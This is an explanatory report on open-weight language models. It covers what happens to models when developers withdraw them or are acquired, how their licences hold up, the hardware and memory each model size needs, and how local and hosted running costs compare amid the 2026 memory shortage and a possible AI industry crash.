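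In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it about a day later. The team explained that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output and said the models would return after testing, but they never did. By then, users had copied two of the three sizes, which the team had published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users put these back on Hugging Face, and commercial hosts went on selling access to the larger one. The team had announced the third size, with 70 billion parameters, but hadn't yet uploaded it, and it was never released.

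The third case caused the most disruption to ordinary users. Runway, a company that makes video-generation tools, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without a public explanation. The model was nearly two years old by then, and many programs and tutorials that fetched it from Runway's address stopped working. Volunteers put up a mirror under a new name, and most users could fix their programs by changing the address. The licence reserved a right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise", but the weights contained no mechanism for Runway to do so.

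All three models were famous, so people rushed to save copies. A little-used model could disappear without anyone writing about it, so these cases are weak evidence about the millions of obscure repositories. They are better evidence about the leading open-weight models, which have many more users today than LLaMA had in its first week.

### What a new owner could do with the licence

People and organisations may still have a copy of a model after losing permission to use it. This matters more to a clinic or a company than to a hobbyist, because an organisation is easier to sue. If a developer is sold, or a bankruptcy estate takes over its assets, the new owner gets whatever rights the developer had kept. In the United States, the buyer of a copyright generally has to respect non-exclusive licences that the previous owner granted in writing, so whether users keep their permission depends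 mainly on what the licence lets the copyright owner do.

| Licence | How long it lasts | What can end a user's rights | Passing on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Perpetual and irrevocable | Suing over patents in the work ends the patent licence | Allowed, with the licence and notices |
| MIT | No stated term | No termination clause | Allowed, with the licence notice |
| Llama 4 | Until termination | Breaking the terms, or suing Meta over its rights in the model | Allowed, with the licence and a "Built with Llama" label |
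| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | No stated term | No termination clause | Allowed, with the licence notice |

The Apache 2.0 licence gives users the best protection. A new owner can't revoke the copyright licence of anyone who keeps to its terms. The owner can delete the official download page, but anyone with a copy of the model may lawfully host it elsewhere, and people who download that copy get the same rights. To stop new downloads, the owner would have to persuade every mirror to remove the model, and it would have no right to demand that.

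The **MIT** licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, is just as permissive but doesn't include the word "irrevocable". Some lawyers argue that an owner can withdraw permission it gave for free. The usual reply is that users relied on the licence to build products, and that the developer benefited when they did. US courts haven't fully settled the question, but a company that bought the developer would find it hard to withdraw permission from users who had followed the terms. A careful company might still prefer Apache 2.0 when two models are otherwise equal.

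Meta's Llama licence gives an owner more power over existing users. Meta can terminate it if a user breaks any of the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission to use it. Users must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which refers readers to a web page for its latest version. A hostile owner might add restrictions to that page and accuse existing users of breaking them. A court probably wouldn't hold old users to rules they never saw, but many companies would stop using the model rather than pay for a legal fight.

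New users of Llama are in a weaker position than existing ones. The licence lets people pass on copies, but each recipient's rights begin when they accept the agreement. If another company acquired Llama, it could remove the official page and argue that it was no longer offering the agreement to anyone new. The licence is also non-transferable, so a company that buys a Llama user may have to accept it again, which takes a few clicks while Meta still offers the model.

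Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This condition gives a new owner of Moonshot no general power to end users' rights. Kimi K3 has a custom licence, so the K2 terms may not apply. Before depending on K3, a company should check whether the model's owner can terminate or amend the licence, whether users may share copies, and whether the licence carries over if the company is itself acquired.

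A developer's bankruptcy changes little for people already using its models. If the estate rejected the licence, users would keep their existing rights under the *Tempnology* decision. Rejection would also free the estate from very little, since the developer of a free model has usually promised no support or updates. The estate might instead seek payment from large companies that had broken the licence terms. Users of Llama models would have more reason to worry about this than users of Apache-licensed ones.

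Owners may have weaker rights than their licences suggest. Publishing the weights ends any claim that they are a trade secret, and US law hasn't settled whether copyright protects numbers that a training algorithm produced. If copyright doesn't protect them, an owner could enforce a licence only as a contract, and might have no claim against someone who downloaded the weights from a mirror without agreeing to the licence. Few businesses would want to rely on this, but it would make it even harder for a buyer to remove copies from the internet.

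### If the hosting platform is sold or closes

Companies that sit between developers and users are acquired too. Mozilla notes that Stripe, a payments company, agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which only passes requests on to model hosts. If Stripe closed OpenRouter, users would have to find a host themselves, but the weights would be unaffected.

The sale of Hugging Face matters much more because so many developers keep their official copies there. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. The companies still expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*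 (2026).

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Deutscher's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that three of those rivals, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, invested in the platform's most recent funding round.

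Nvidia has little reason to delete popular models. It sells the chips that people use to run them, and it has published more than 500 of its own on Hugging Face. 观察者网 argues that Nvidia is paying for the 18 million developers who habitually look for models there, since most of the models were already free. The price is more than 80 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of about $150 million, and Nvidia would waste that money by making the platform less useful.

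Smaller changes are easier to imagine. A new owner could charge for storage, delete repositories that nobody visits, or make models for competing chips harder to find. Huang has promised openness and choice of hardware, but he has not promised to keep old files for any particular length of time. Owners also sometimes lose interest in sites they have bought. Meta acquired Papers with Code, a widely used index of machine-learning research, in 2019 and closed it in 2025.

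If Hugging Face closed with a few months' notice, volunteers could save the most important models quite cheaply. Most of the 200 most downloaded models are far smaller than a terabyte, but even at a terabyte each, all 200 would fit on ten 20-terabyte hard drives. Saving the millions of less popular repositories would be a much bigger job, and somebody would have to decide which were worth keeping.

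A sudden closure would be worse. The leading models would still be on ModelScope, on third-party hosts' servers and on the machines of companies that use them, but many specialised models would be gone. Users would also lose the shared record of which files were official, with their checksums, licence texts and version histories. The clinic might find several files online with the right name and be unable to tell which one the developer had published, unless it had saved the checksums before its disk failed.

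## What hardware it takes to run an open-weight model

A clinic that has found a genuine copy of a model still needs a computer with enough memory to hold the weights. That memory also has to be fast enough for the model to produce text at a tolerable speed. Processing power matters a lot in training but is usually less of a problem when a single user runs the model.

### Memory

To run a model at full speed, a computer keeps all the weights in working memory, not just on its disk. The space they take is easy to estimate:

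> memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many developers publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters, would need 62 GB of memory, about twice what the largest consumer graphics card holds. At 4 bits, it needs 15.5 GB. Google gives a figure of 17.5 GB, which allows for some overhead.

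Quantisation can reduce each weight from 16 bits to 4. A program divides the weights into small groups, stores a scaling factor for each group, and rounds every weight to one of the sixteen values that four bits can represent. The scaling factors take up space too, so a "4-bit" file is usually a little larger than the formula predicts.

Rounding a model's weights loses information, but only a little when done carefully. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and its weights take up 706 GiB at 16 bits (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Storing most of them at 8 bits reduced this to 364 GiB and left the average score on three short tests practically unchanged. Using 4 bits instead reduced it to 214 GiB and lowered the average by 0.74 points. Scores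 on three harder exams fell by less than a point each. These were single runs on fairly short tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how well a 4-bit model would work on its own for hours.

A developer can reduce the loss by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with rounded values. Google offers versions of Gemma 4 made this way, and Moonshot AI used the same approach for Kimi K3. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that K3's published weights are 4-bit by design. But users can't shrink the download to a quarter of its size, as they can with a 16-bit model, because Moonshot has already made most of that reduction.

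The computer also needs working memory for the text. A model stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them for the next one. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. In the K2-Horizon model with 7 billion parameters, each token adds 144 KiB. A consultation note of 2,000 tokens would need less than 0.3 GiB, but a medical history of 100,000 tokens would need almost 14 GiB, compared with 17 GiB for the weights at 16 bits. At the model's limit of about half a million tokens, the cache would reach 72 GiB. Two people using the model at once can share the weights but need separate caches.

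### Speed

For each token the model writes, the processor has to read all the active weights from memory. It does only about two arithmetic operations with each weight, so it spends most of its time waiting for the memory to deliver more. For one user, this sets a ceiling on speed:

> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory. Most of the bytes it reads are weights, but the KV cache adds a lot when the text is long.

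NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Video Card Specifications*. The weights of Gemma 4 31B take up 15.5 GB at 4 bits, so they fit easily. The card reads all of them for every token, which limits it to 1,792 ÷ 15.5, or about 115 tokens a second. At that speed, a 400-word referral letter of roughly 550 tokens would take about five seconds. On a computer with 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it would take at least 21 seconds, which most clinics could accept.

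Real machines run below their theoretical speed, and the fastest ones fall furthest short of it. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, with one request at a time. In the main test, the slowest GPU, the L4, reached about 81% of its theoretical speed. The H100, which has eleven times the L4's memory bandwidth, reached only 27% because it finished each small step before the CPU could issue the next one.

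With the best software Chen found for each, the L4 took 17 milliseconds per token and the H100 took 12. The comparison favors the L4, which ran a 4-bit version of the model while the H100 ran the 16-bit version. Even so, a single user gets much less from an expensive chip than its specifications suggest.

Chen's results also show that the speed gained from quantisation depends on the software. A 4-bit model should need to read about a quarter as much data per token as the original, but two common software packages cut the L4's time per token only from 62 milliseconds to 59 and 45, while a third cut it to 17. Someone who finds a quantised model no faster than the original may only need a different program.

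These figures assume that the weights fit in memory. *LazyWeights* (2026), which studies small devices, also counts the time taken to read weights from storage, which takes up most of the total when the weights don't fit. If half of Gemma's 15.5 GB had to be read from a solid-state drive at 7 GB a second, each token would take more than a second and the clinic's letter would take about ten minutes.

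A company serving many people can generate far more text with the same hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when requests are processed together in a batch, each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. The clinic has only one doctor waiting for one letter, so each reading produces a single token.

### Models that use only some of their weights

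Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks (the experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The weights that a token passes through are called its active parameters.

Google's Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 2 GB per token, compared with 15.5 GB for the 31B model, so its maximum speed on the same card is nearly eight times as high. It still needs 14.4 GB of memory because the next token may use different experts (groups of parameters), and the computer must keep all of them loaded.

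In mixture-of-experts models, the difference between the weights stored and the weights read per token grows with size. The largest K2-Horizon model stores 706 GiB of weights at 16 bits but reads only 47 GiB per token. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family reads more, 62 GiB, because it uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as workstations, as long as the whole model fits.

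Kimi K3 takes the design much further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced the model in July as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token, the router picks 16 of 896 experts in nearly every layer, and 104 billion parameters are active. The files take up about 1.56 TB.

A server that can read 400 GB/s can produce at most about 3 tokens a second, because each token reads about 137 GB. A breakdown of the files by the chipmaker AMD (2026) lists 1,446 GB of routed experts, of which one token needs about 26 GB. The attention layers, shared experts and other parts add roughly 111 GB. Assuming that a token reads 104/2,800 of the files would give only about 58 GB per token, and up to 7 tokens a second. That estimate is too optimistic because the routed experts are in the 4-bit format, while most of the weights that every token uses are in 16-bit.

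At that speed K3 would write the clinic's letter in about three minutes, but it always generates reasoning text first, according to Moonshot AI's page for the model. If it produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the doctor would wait almost half an hour before the letter began.

Rounding the remaining weights to 4 bits would bring the maximum speed back to about 7 tokens a second, but would probably reduce quality somewhat. When the K2-Horizon team extended 8-bit rounding to the attention and dense layers of its largest model, the average score fell by 0.88 points and memory use fell only slightly.

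Hobbyists are trying to get around these limits. One, posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, planned to run K3 on a used two-processor server with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. The hobbyist had not built the machine but expected it to generate 3 to 6 tokens a second. It would keep the routed experts in main memory and everything else on two old graphics cards. Those cards have 64 GB in total, but the other weights take more than 110 GB, so the plan would work only if someone compressed them further.

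Moonshot AI's *deploy guidance* gives a measured speed for a similar arrangement with Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with about a trillion parameters. A server that split the model between eight GPUs and two ordinary processors generated 24.5 tokens a second while handling 48 requests, or about half a token a second for each request.

### Eight accelerators or sixty-four

AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which are chips built for AI in data centres. The weights filled about two-thirds of each accelerator's memory. The cache for a text of a million tokens would bring that to 71%, leaving room for the software's other needs. The cache is small for such a long text because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a record that grows with every token.

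AMD tested the setup on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per text, and made no claims about speed. The bandwidth formula gives a maximum of about 300 tokens a second for one user, since each accelerator reads about 27 GB per token at 8,000 GB/s. Chen's measurements on fast chips suggest the real speed would be much lower, but it would still be far above what the hobbyist hoped for.

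Running K3 on fewer than eight accelerators is difficult, even for a single user. Dugan, whose employer DigitalOcean rents out such servers, calculates that six could hold the model and one user's text. But the software splits each layer across two, four or eight chips, and cloud companies generally rent these chips singly or in eights. K3 needs more chips if each has less memory. Lambda, another cloud company, runs one copy across 16 GPUs, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide for a widely used inference program, includes a configuration that needs two servers of NVIDIA's H200 chips.

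Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, but the model will run on fewer, which is consistent with AMD's result. A company with thousands of users can spread the experts over many chips and send each expert a large batch of tokens, so that each read of its weights processes more tokens. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so Moonshot wants very fast links between them.

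A server with eight accelerators is the smallest sensible machine for K3, but it is far more than the clinic needs and big enough for a whole hospital group. Dugan estimates that one such server has room for about 600 requests at once if the texts are short, or about 40 at a million tokens each.

### From a phone to a cluster

| Hardware | Memory available for a model | A current model that fits | Space for its weights | Who typically has it |
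|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | A few GB | Gemma 4 E2B | 1.1 GB in its mobile format | Much of the public |
| Laptop | 8–16 GB | Gemma 4 12B | 6.7 GB at 4 bits | Households, most offices |
| One graphics card | 24–32 GB | Gemma 4 31B | 17.5 GB at 4 bits | Gamers, students, developers, small firms |
| Large-memory workstation | 192–512 GB | GLM-5.3-Flash | About 160 GB at 4 bits | Serious hobbyists, research groups, some businesses |
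| One server with eight accelerators | 1–2.5 TB | GLM-5.3, or Kimi K3 on the newest chips | About 743 GB at 8 bits; 1.56 TB for K3 | Universities, larger companies, hosts |
| Cluster of 64 or more accelerators | Many TB | Kimi K3 as Moonshot recommends | 1.56 TB per copy | Cloud companies, AI developers, some governments |

The phone models work offline, according to *Gemma 4*, Google's announcement of the model family. They would be the hardest to take away because people already carry the hardware. A laptop can hold a larger model, but the operating system and other programs also need memory, so a laptop with 16 GB of memory has less than that available for weights.

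Google DeepMind presents the 12B, 26B and 31B models on its *Gemma 4* product page as suitable for the consumer GPUs that students, researchers and developers use. A clinic could put such a card in an ordinary desktop computer, although NVIDIA specifies a 1,000-watt power supply for one such card, the RTX 5090. A desktop with a consumer GPU is the most capable setup that one person can manage without much specialist knowledge.

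Large-memory workstations benefit most from mixture-of-experts models. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion per token, so at 4 bits it needs about 160 GB of memory but reads only about 9 GB per token. With 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it can generate at most about 44 tokens a second. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for each token is less than a quarter of the size, but *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that it reaches only 10 or 11 tokens a second on the same bandwidth.

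Measurements at this level are incomplete but encouraging. A K2-Horizon model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, generated almost 60 tokens a second on a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory. It used only 26.5 GB, so it would also fit on a large graphics card. A hobbyist reported on Moonshot's Hugging Face page that DeepSeek V4 Flash generated about 15 tokens a second on a second-hand server with no graphics card. The model was heavily compressed, to 2 bits, and the hobbyist didn't say how much quality it had lost.

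The accelerators in an eight-accelerator server can together draw more than ten kilowatts, too much for an ordinary office socket. The server also needs substantial cooling and someone who knows how to run it. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model page lists one compatible Dell machine for Kimi K3, a server with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators. Many universities and large companies have servers like this, but often with older chips, in which case holding K3 would take a second server.

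Some individuals may still be able to run K3 at home by building a small cluster. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user suggested linking sixteen DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Together they would have about 2 TB, enough for K3, and would draw around 2,500 watts. The user didn't report having tried it.

### Open-weight no longer means local

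The largest version of LLaMA, the leaked model that people soon ran on laptops, had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 33 GB at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 has 43 times as many. In July, its developer, Moonshot AI, wrote that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

Small models have also improved. From data ending in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be longer in real use. But the strongest open-weight models are now too large for most people's machines, and quantisation can't shrink them enough to fit when the developer has already used it.

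If the large developers failed, the clinic could keep using Gemma 4 31B for as long as its graphics card worked. It could use Kimi K3 only if a university, a hospital group or a third-party host kept a server running and gave it access, even if the clinic had all 1.56 TB of the weights on its own disk.

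## What local running costs, and how an industry crash would change it

A clinic that runs its own model has to buy a computer and pay for its power. Spread over the text it produces, the cost is:

> cost per token = (hardware cost per hour ÷ utilisation + power cost per hour of use) ÷ tokens per hour of use

Utilisation is the share of time the hardware spends doing useful work. Suppose a machine costs $4,000, lasts three years, draws 600 watts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and generates 50 tokens a second. The hardware costs about 15 cents per hour over the three years, whether or not it is in use, and power costs 9 cents per hour of use. If the machine runs constantly, a million tokens cost about $1.35. If it runs 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, each hour of use must cover twenty hours of hardware cost, and a million tokens cost about $17.

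### Late 2026 prices

In January 2026, $4,000 was a fair price for such a machine. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) puts the RTX 5090 graphics card at $2,000, which leaves $2,000 for the rest of the computer. By September, a standard card cost $5,090 (TechSpot, *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*, 2026). Around the same time, third-party sellers were asking as much as $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). In November, the cheapest air-cooled cards at Newegg, a large American retailer, cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*).

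| Price of the card | Price of the machine | Cost per million tokens, always busy | Busy 25% of the time | Busy 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (January) | $4,000 | $1.35 | $3.90 | $17 |
| $5,090 (September, standard card) | $7,090 | $2.00 | $6.50 | $30 |
| $6,000 (November, cheapest air-cooled) | $8,000 | $2.20 | $7.30 | $34 |
| $9,500 (September, highest asking price) | $11,500 | $2.90 | $10.20 | $49 |

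The table probably understates current costs, since it assumes the rest of the computer still costs $2,000 even though memory prices have risen. Graphics card prices are still rising. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found a 35% rise in three months, and Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, expected NVIDIA to raise list prices by up to $500.

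Hosted prices are far lower than the cost of running a model locally. *The Real Cost of Using AI in 2026*, adlrocha's comparison based on his own bills, gives the hosted price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. A cut-down version of the model runs at 14 to 24 tokens a second on a desktop computer that has 128 GB of memory and now costs about $4,500. At 20 tokens a second and an assumed 150 watts, generating a million tokens costs about $2.70 if the machine is always busy and $48 if it is busy 5% of the time.

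The comparison slightly understates the hosted cost, because the hosted service also charges for input. adlrocha sends six tokens for every one he gets back, so his real hosted cost is about $1.12 per million output tokens. That is still less than half the cost of a local machine running constantly. His own machine would run only 2% of the time, because he uses about 13 million output tokens a year.

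The clinic would use its machine even less, about seven minutes a day for forty letters. Over three years, an $8,000 machine would write 30,000 letters at roughly 27 cents each. At DeepSeek's hosted prices, all 30,000 would cost about $13, including the consultation notes sent as input.

### Why a shared server is cheaper

A server that batches requests uses each weight it reads for many people's texts at once. The technical note *token economics* (2026) estimates that a data-centre chip can do enough arithmetic to serve roughly 300 texts with each weight it reads. In a mixture-of-experts model that uses one expert in eight, only an eighth of the texts need any given expert, so the server needs about 2,400 texts to use the chip's arithmetic fully.

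Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer for each one. *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives figures for one of the larger open-weight models. An owner of NVIDIA B200 chips can serve it for about $0.05 per million tokens when handling around 37 requests at a time, or about $0.11 when handling five with a faster response for each user.

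A server also needs a steady supply of requests to keep the cost per token low. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, rented H100 chips at $6.98 an hour each and varied how often requests arrived. Serving a model with 8 billion parameters cost $7.60 per million tokens of output at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.31 at full load. Patil calls one request a second "near idle", but it is more than 80,000 requests a day. At full load, some users waited over seven seconds for the first word, which is too long for conversation. Keeping delays within the limits of a typical business contract raised the cost by 13% to 91%, depending on the model. Patil used random text and switched off some common optimisations, so a well-run host should do better.

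Running models locally doesn't require a large company. Knoop and Holtmann ran models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards, with up to 256 requests at once. They estimated a cost of $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, including hardware. Even if today's prices tripled the hardware part of that cost, a busy office server would be competitive. They also calculated that the hardware would pay for itself within four months, but this assumes 30 million tokens a day, and the clinic's letters come to 22,000 tokens a day.

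Large models are harder for an institution to run cheaply. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that a server for Kimi K2 would cost $240,000 and produce about 507 million tokens a month if fully used for eight hours every working day. Over three years, the server would cost $13 per million tokens, excluding electricity and at prices from before the shortage. A hospital group would probably use it less than that and so pay more per token.

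Electricity is a minor expense for one user. At a hundred answers a day, the least efficient small model in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) would use less than 8 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs a couple of euros. Large models use more. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) measured 6 to 10 watt-hours per query for big open-weight models on a Mac Studio, compared with an estimated 1.6 for shared cloud services. Even 10 watt-hours costs 0.15 cents at the price used above.

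### The memory shortage

Graphics cards became expensive mainly because AI companies are buying the memory that goes into them. The same few manufacturers make memory for phones, PCs, graphics cards and data-centre accelerators, and can move much of their production from one kind to another.

Memory prices began to climb in autumn 2025 as large technology companies set their 2026 data-centre budgets. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) describes what followed. In October 2025 OpenAI signed deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which news reports described as 40% of world output. By early December the industry had three weeks of stock left, down from nine and a half in July. Micron, the third big manufacturer, announced it would wind down its consumer brand to focus on AI customers. By February 2026 the price of DRAM, the working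 memory in nearly all computers, had risen more than 600%.

Those are mostly prices for immediate delivery. Contract prices, which large buyers pay, rose more slowly, but they still increased about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to adlrocha, another 58% to 63% in the second. They therefore roughly tripled in six months. New factories won't add much capacity until 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix's leadership has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

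Burch suggests that OpenAI may be buying memory partly to stop people from running models on their own devices. She calculates that its planned data centres need less than 30% of the memory it has ordered. This argument is weak because it compares a full year of deliveries at the maximum rate, which Burch expects manufacturers to reach only around 2029, with the needs of a single building programme. She also admits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI is securing supplies for later growth. The shortage makes local AI more expensive, but there is no good evidence that anyone intended this.

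### Old chips against new ones

The shortage also affects which companies could afford to run open-weight models for everyone else. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's leading supercomputing centre, studied this in July. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) that a chip reads from memory. The unit suits models because reading weights takes up most of the work of producing text, and it allows a comparison of chips without choosing a particular model:

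> cost per petabyte = (hardware + power + operations, per hour) ÷ petabytes read per hour

Matsuoka assumes that a complete system costs 1.5 times the price of its chips and that its owner spreads this over four years. Power costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling and other overheads, and operations cost $0.25 per chip per hour. Chips achieve between 50% and 62% of their theoretical memory bandwidth, depending on their generation. With these figures, a company that buys new GB300 chips in 2026 compares with one whose H100s are already paid for as follows:

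| | New GB300 | H100 already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per hour | $2.35 (at $55,000 a chip) | Not counted |
| Power, per hour | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Operations, per hour | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Petabytes read per hour | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.174 | $0.054 |

The new entrant's costs are 3.2 times those of established operators. The gap narrows to 1.9 times in 2027, when a better generation of chips arrives, then widens by 2029 to about three times if memory prices return to normal, or more than four if they don't. The gap never closes, because each generation of chips becomes cheap to run once its owner has paid for it. By the time an entrant has paid off its first chips, established operators have paid off newer ones and can make a profit at prices where the entrant will lose money.

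Old chips are less useful for the largest models. Matsuoka points out that GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, fits on three GB300s but needs about ten H100s, and the traffic between so many chips slows them down. Old chips also occupy power connections that newer ones could use more productively.

More importantly, the comparison leaves out what the old chips could earn elsewhere. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, the founder of SemiAnalysis explains why an H100 is worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. On Matsuoka's figures, an owner who can rent out an H100 for more than about $1.05 an hour gives up at least as much by using it as an entrant spends on new chips. While chips are scarce, the established operator's advantage is therefore mostly extra profit that it could earn by renting out its chips instead of serving models. The advantage matters more in a slump, when that operator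 can stay in business at prices that would ruin a newcomer.

The cost per petabyte of memory read also helps explain why running models locally is expensive. The clinic's $8,000 machine, running Gemma 4 31B at 50 tokens a second, reads about 2.8 petabytes an hour. If it were always busy, each petabyte would cost about $0.14, less than on a new GB300. Local running still costs more per token because each read serves only one person and the card is idle most of the day.

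### How likely a crash is, on Matsuoka's figures

Matsuoka calculates how fast demand must grow to keep the planned data centres in business. Announced plans would increase capacity about 2.6 times by 2029. Each token needs about 30% less memory traffic every year as software and models improve, so if people use twice as many tokens each year, demand for hardware grows by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times a year. Over three years, demand would grow about 2.7 times, just enough to fill the planned capacity. If token use grows only 1.5 times a year, the data centres will be less than half used by 2029.

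Actual growth looks much faster. Google's systems processed seven times as many tokens in May 2026 as a year before. Matsuoka discounts such figures heavily because they include AI summaries that nobody requested, usage sold below cost, and agents rereading the same text. He puts underlying growth at two- to threefold a year. He gives a 25% chance to a crash, in which demand grows too slowly or cheap open-weight models push down the price of closed ones. That probability is a personal judgement that moved from 15% to 30% to 25% over successive drafts, so the calculation of how fast demand must grow is more useful.

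In this scenario, local running helps cause the crash. Data centres lose revenue each time a company moves work to its own machines, even if total AI use keeps growing.

### What would get cheaper, and for whom

After a crash, lenders and bankruptcy courts would sell accelerators in large numbers. By Matsuoka's formula, a buyer who got GB300 systems at 80% off would pay about $0.055 per petabyte, almost exactly the same as an owner of paid-off H100s. Newcomers with cash at the right moment could therefore match existing owners' costs. They might include universities, hospital groups and governments, although these would still need suitable buildings and staff.

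Households would gain much less from these sales, because the newest accelerators don't fit in ordinary PCs. Nobody can salvage their memory for a PC either, since manufacturers mount it beside the processor in one package. Some older data-centre cards, such as the plug-in version of the A100, fit in a workstation with extra cooling and would suit serious hobbyists and small firms.

Cheaper new memory would help ordinary buyers more. If demand fell just as the new factories opened in 2027 and 2028, Matsuoka expects a glut like those that followed earlier memory booms. If the RTX 5090 went back to $2,000, the clinic's cost per token would roughly halve.

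Low prices might not last. Memory manufacturers cut production sharply in 2023, after the pandemic boom in computer sales ended, and prices recovered. Manufacturers could cut production again or cancel unfinished factories, and chip designers that had lost their biggest customers would have less money for new products. The best time to buy would probably be a year or two after the crash began, once the surplus had reached shops and before the cuts raised prices.

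### Subsidised prices

A crash could also end prices that depend on investors' money. adlrocha cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly subscription lets a heavy user consume $8,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic, or $14,000 worth from OpenAI, at their published API rates. He advises people to take advantage of the low price but not to rely on it.

The true subsidy is much smaller than these figures, because the published rates are well above the cost of serving a model. If the cost were a tenth of the published rate, the $8,000 of usage would cost Anthropic $800. Anthropic would still lose a lot on this customer, but most subscribers use far less. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was launching a cheaper rival service, as saying that some competitors had "very high margins".

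Hosted open-weight models probably have less subsidy to lose. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect the prices of these models to stay close to the cost of the hardware, because any company can offer the same model and undercut more expensive rivals. Some Chinese developers may still be selling access to their own models at a loss.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of the fall came from new models that did the same work with less computing, so prices would fall more slowly if developers stopped releasing new models. Prices for individual models sometimes rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering old ones. Those increases would affect users more if they had no new models to switch to.

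Even if hosted prices rose sharply, hosting would still be cheaper for light users. Prices would have to rise about 600-fold before the clinic saved money by buying its $8,000 machine, and about 100-fold for adlrocha, who compared his $15 a year in hosted costs with a $4,500 computer. If people like these turn to local models after a crash, it will be for reasons other than token prices.

### Third-party hosts in a crash

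Third-party hosts keep costs low by sharing servers among customers, who can switch hosts if one fails. But an industry-wide crash might hit many hosts at once. Hosts are already under pressure because many bought chips at high prices and compete with companies whose chips cost less. Meta and SpaceX's AI business have begun renting out spare capacity, and shares in specialist cloud companies fell sharply on the news. *Inference Platforms* (2026), a report by the investor Activant Capital, argues that the hosts with the most efficient software could take over much of the market.

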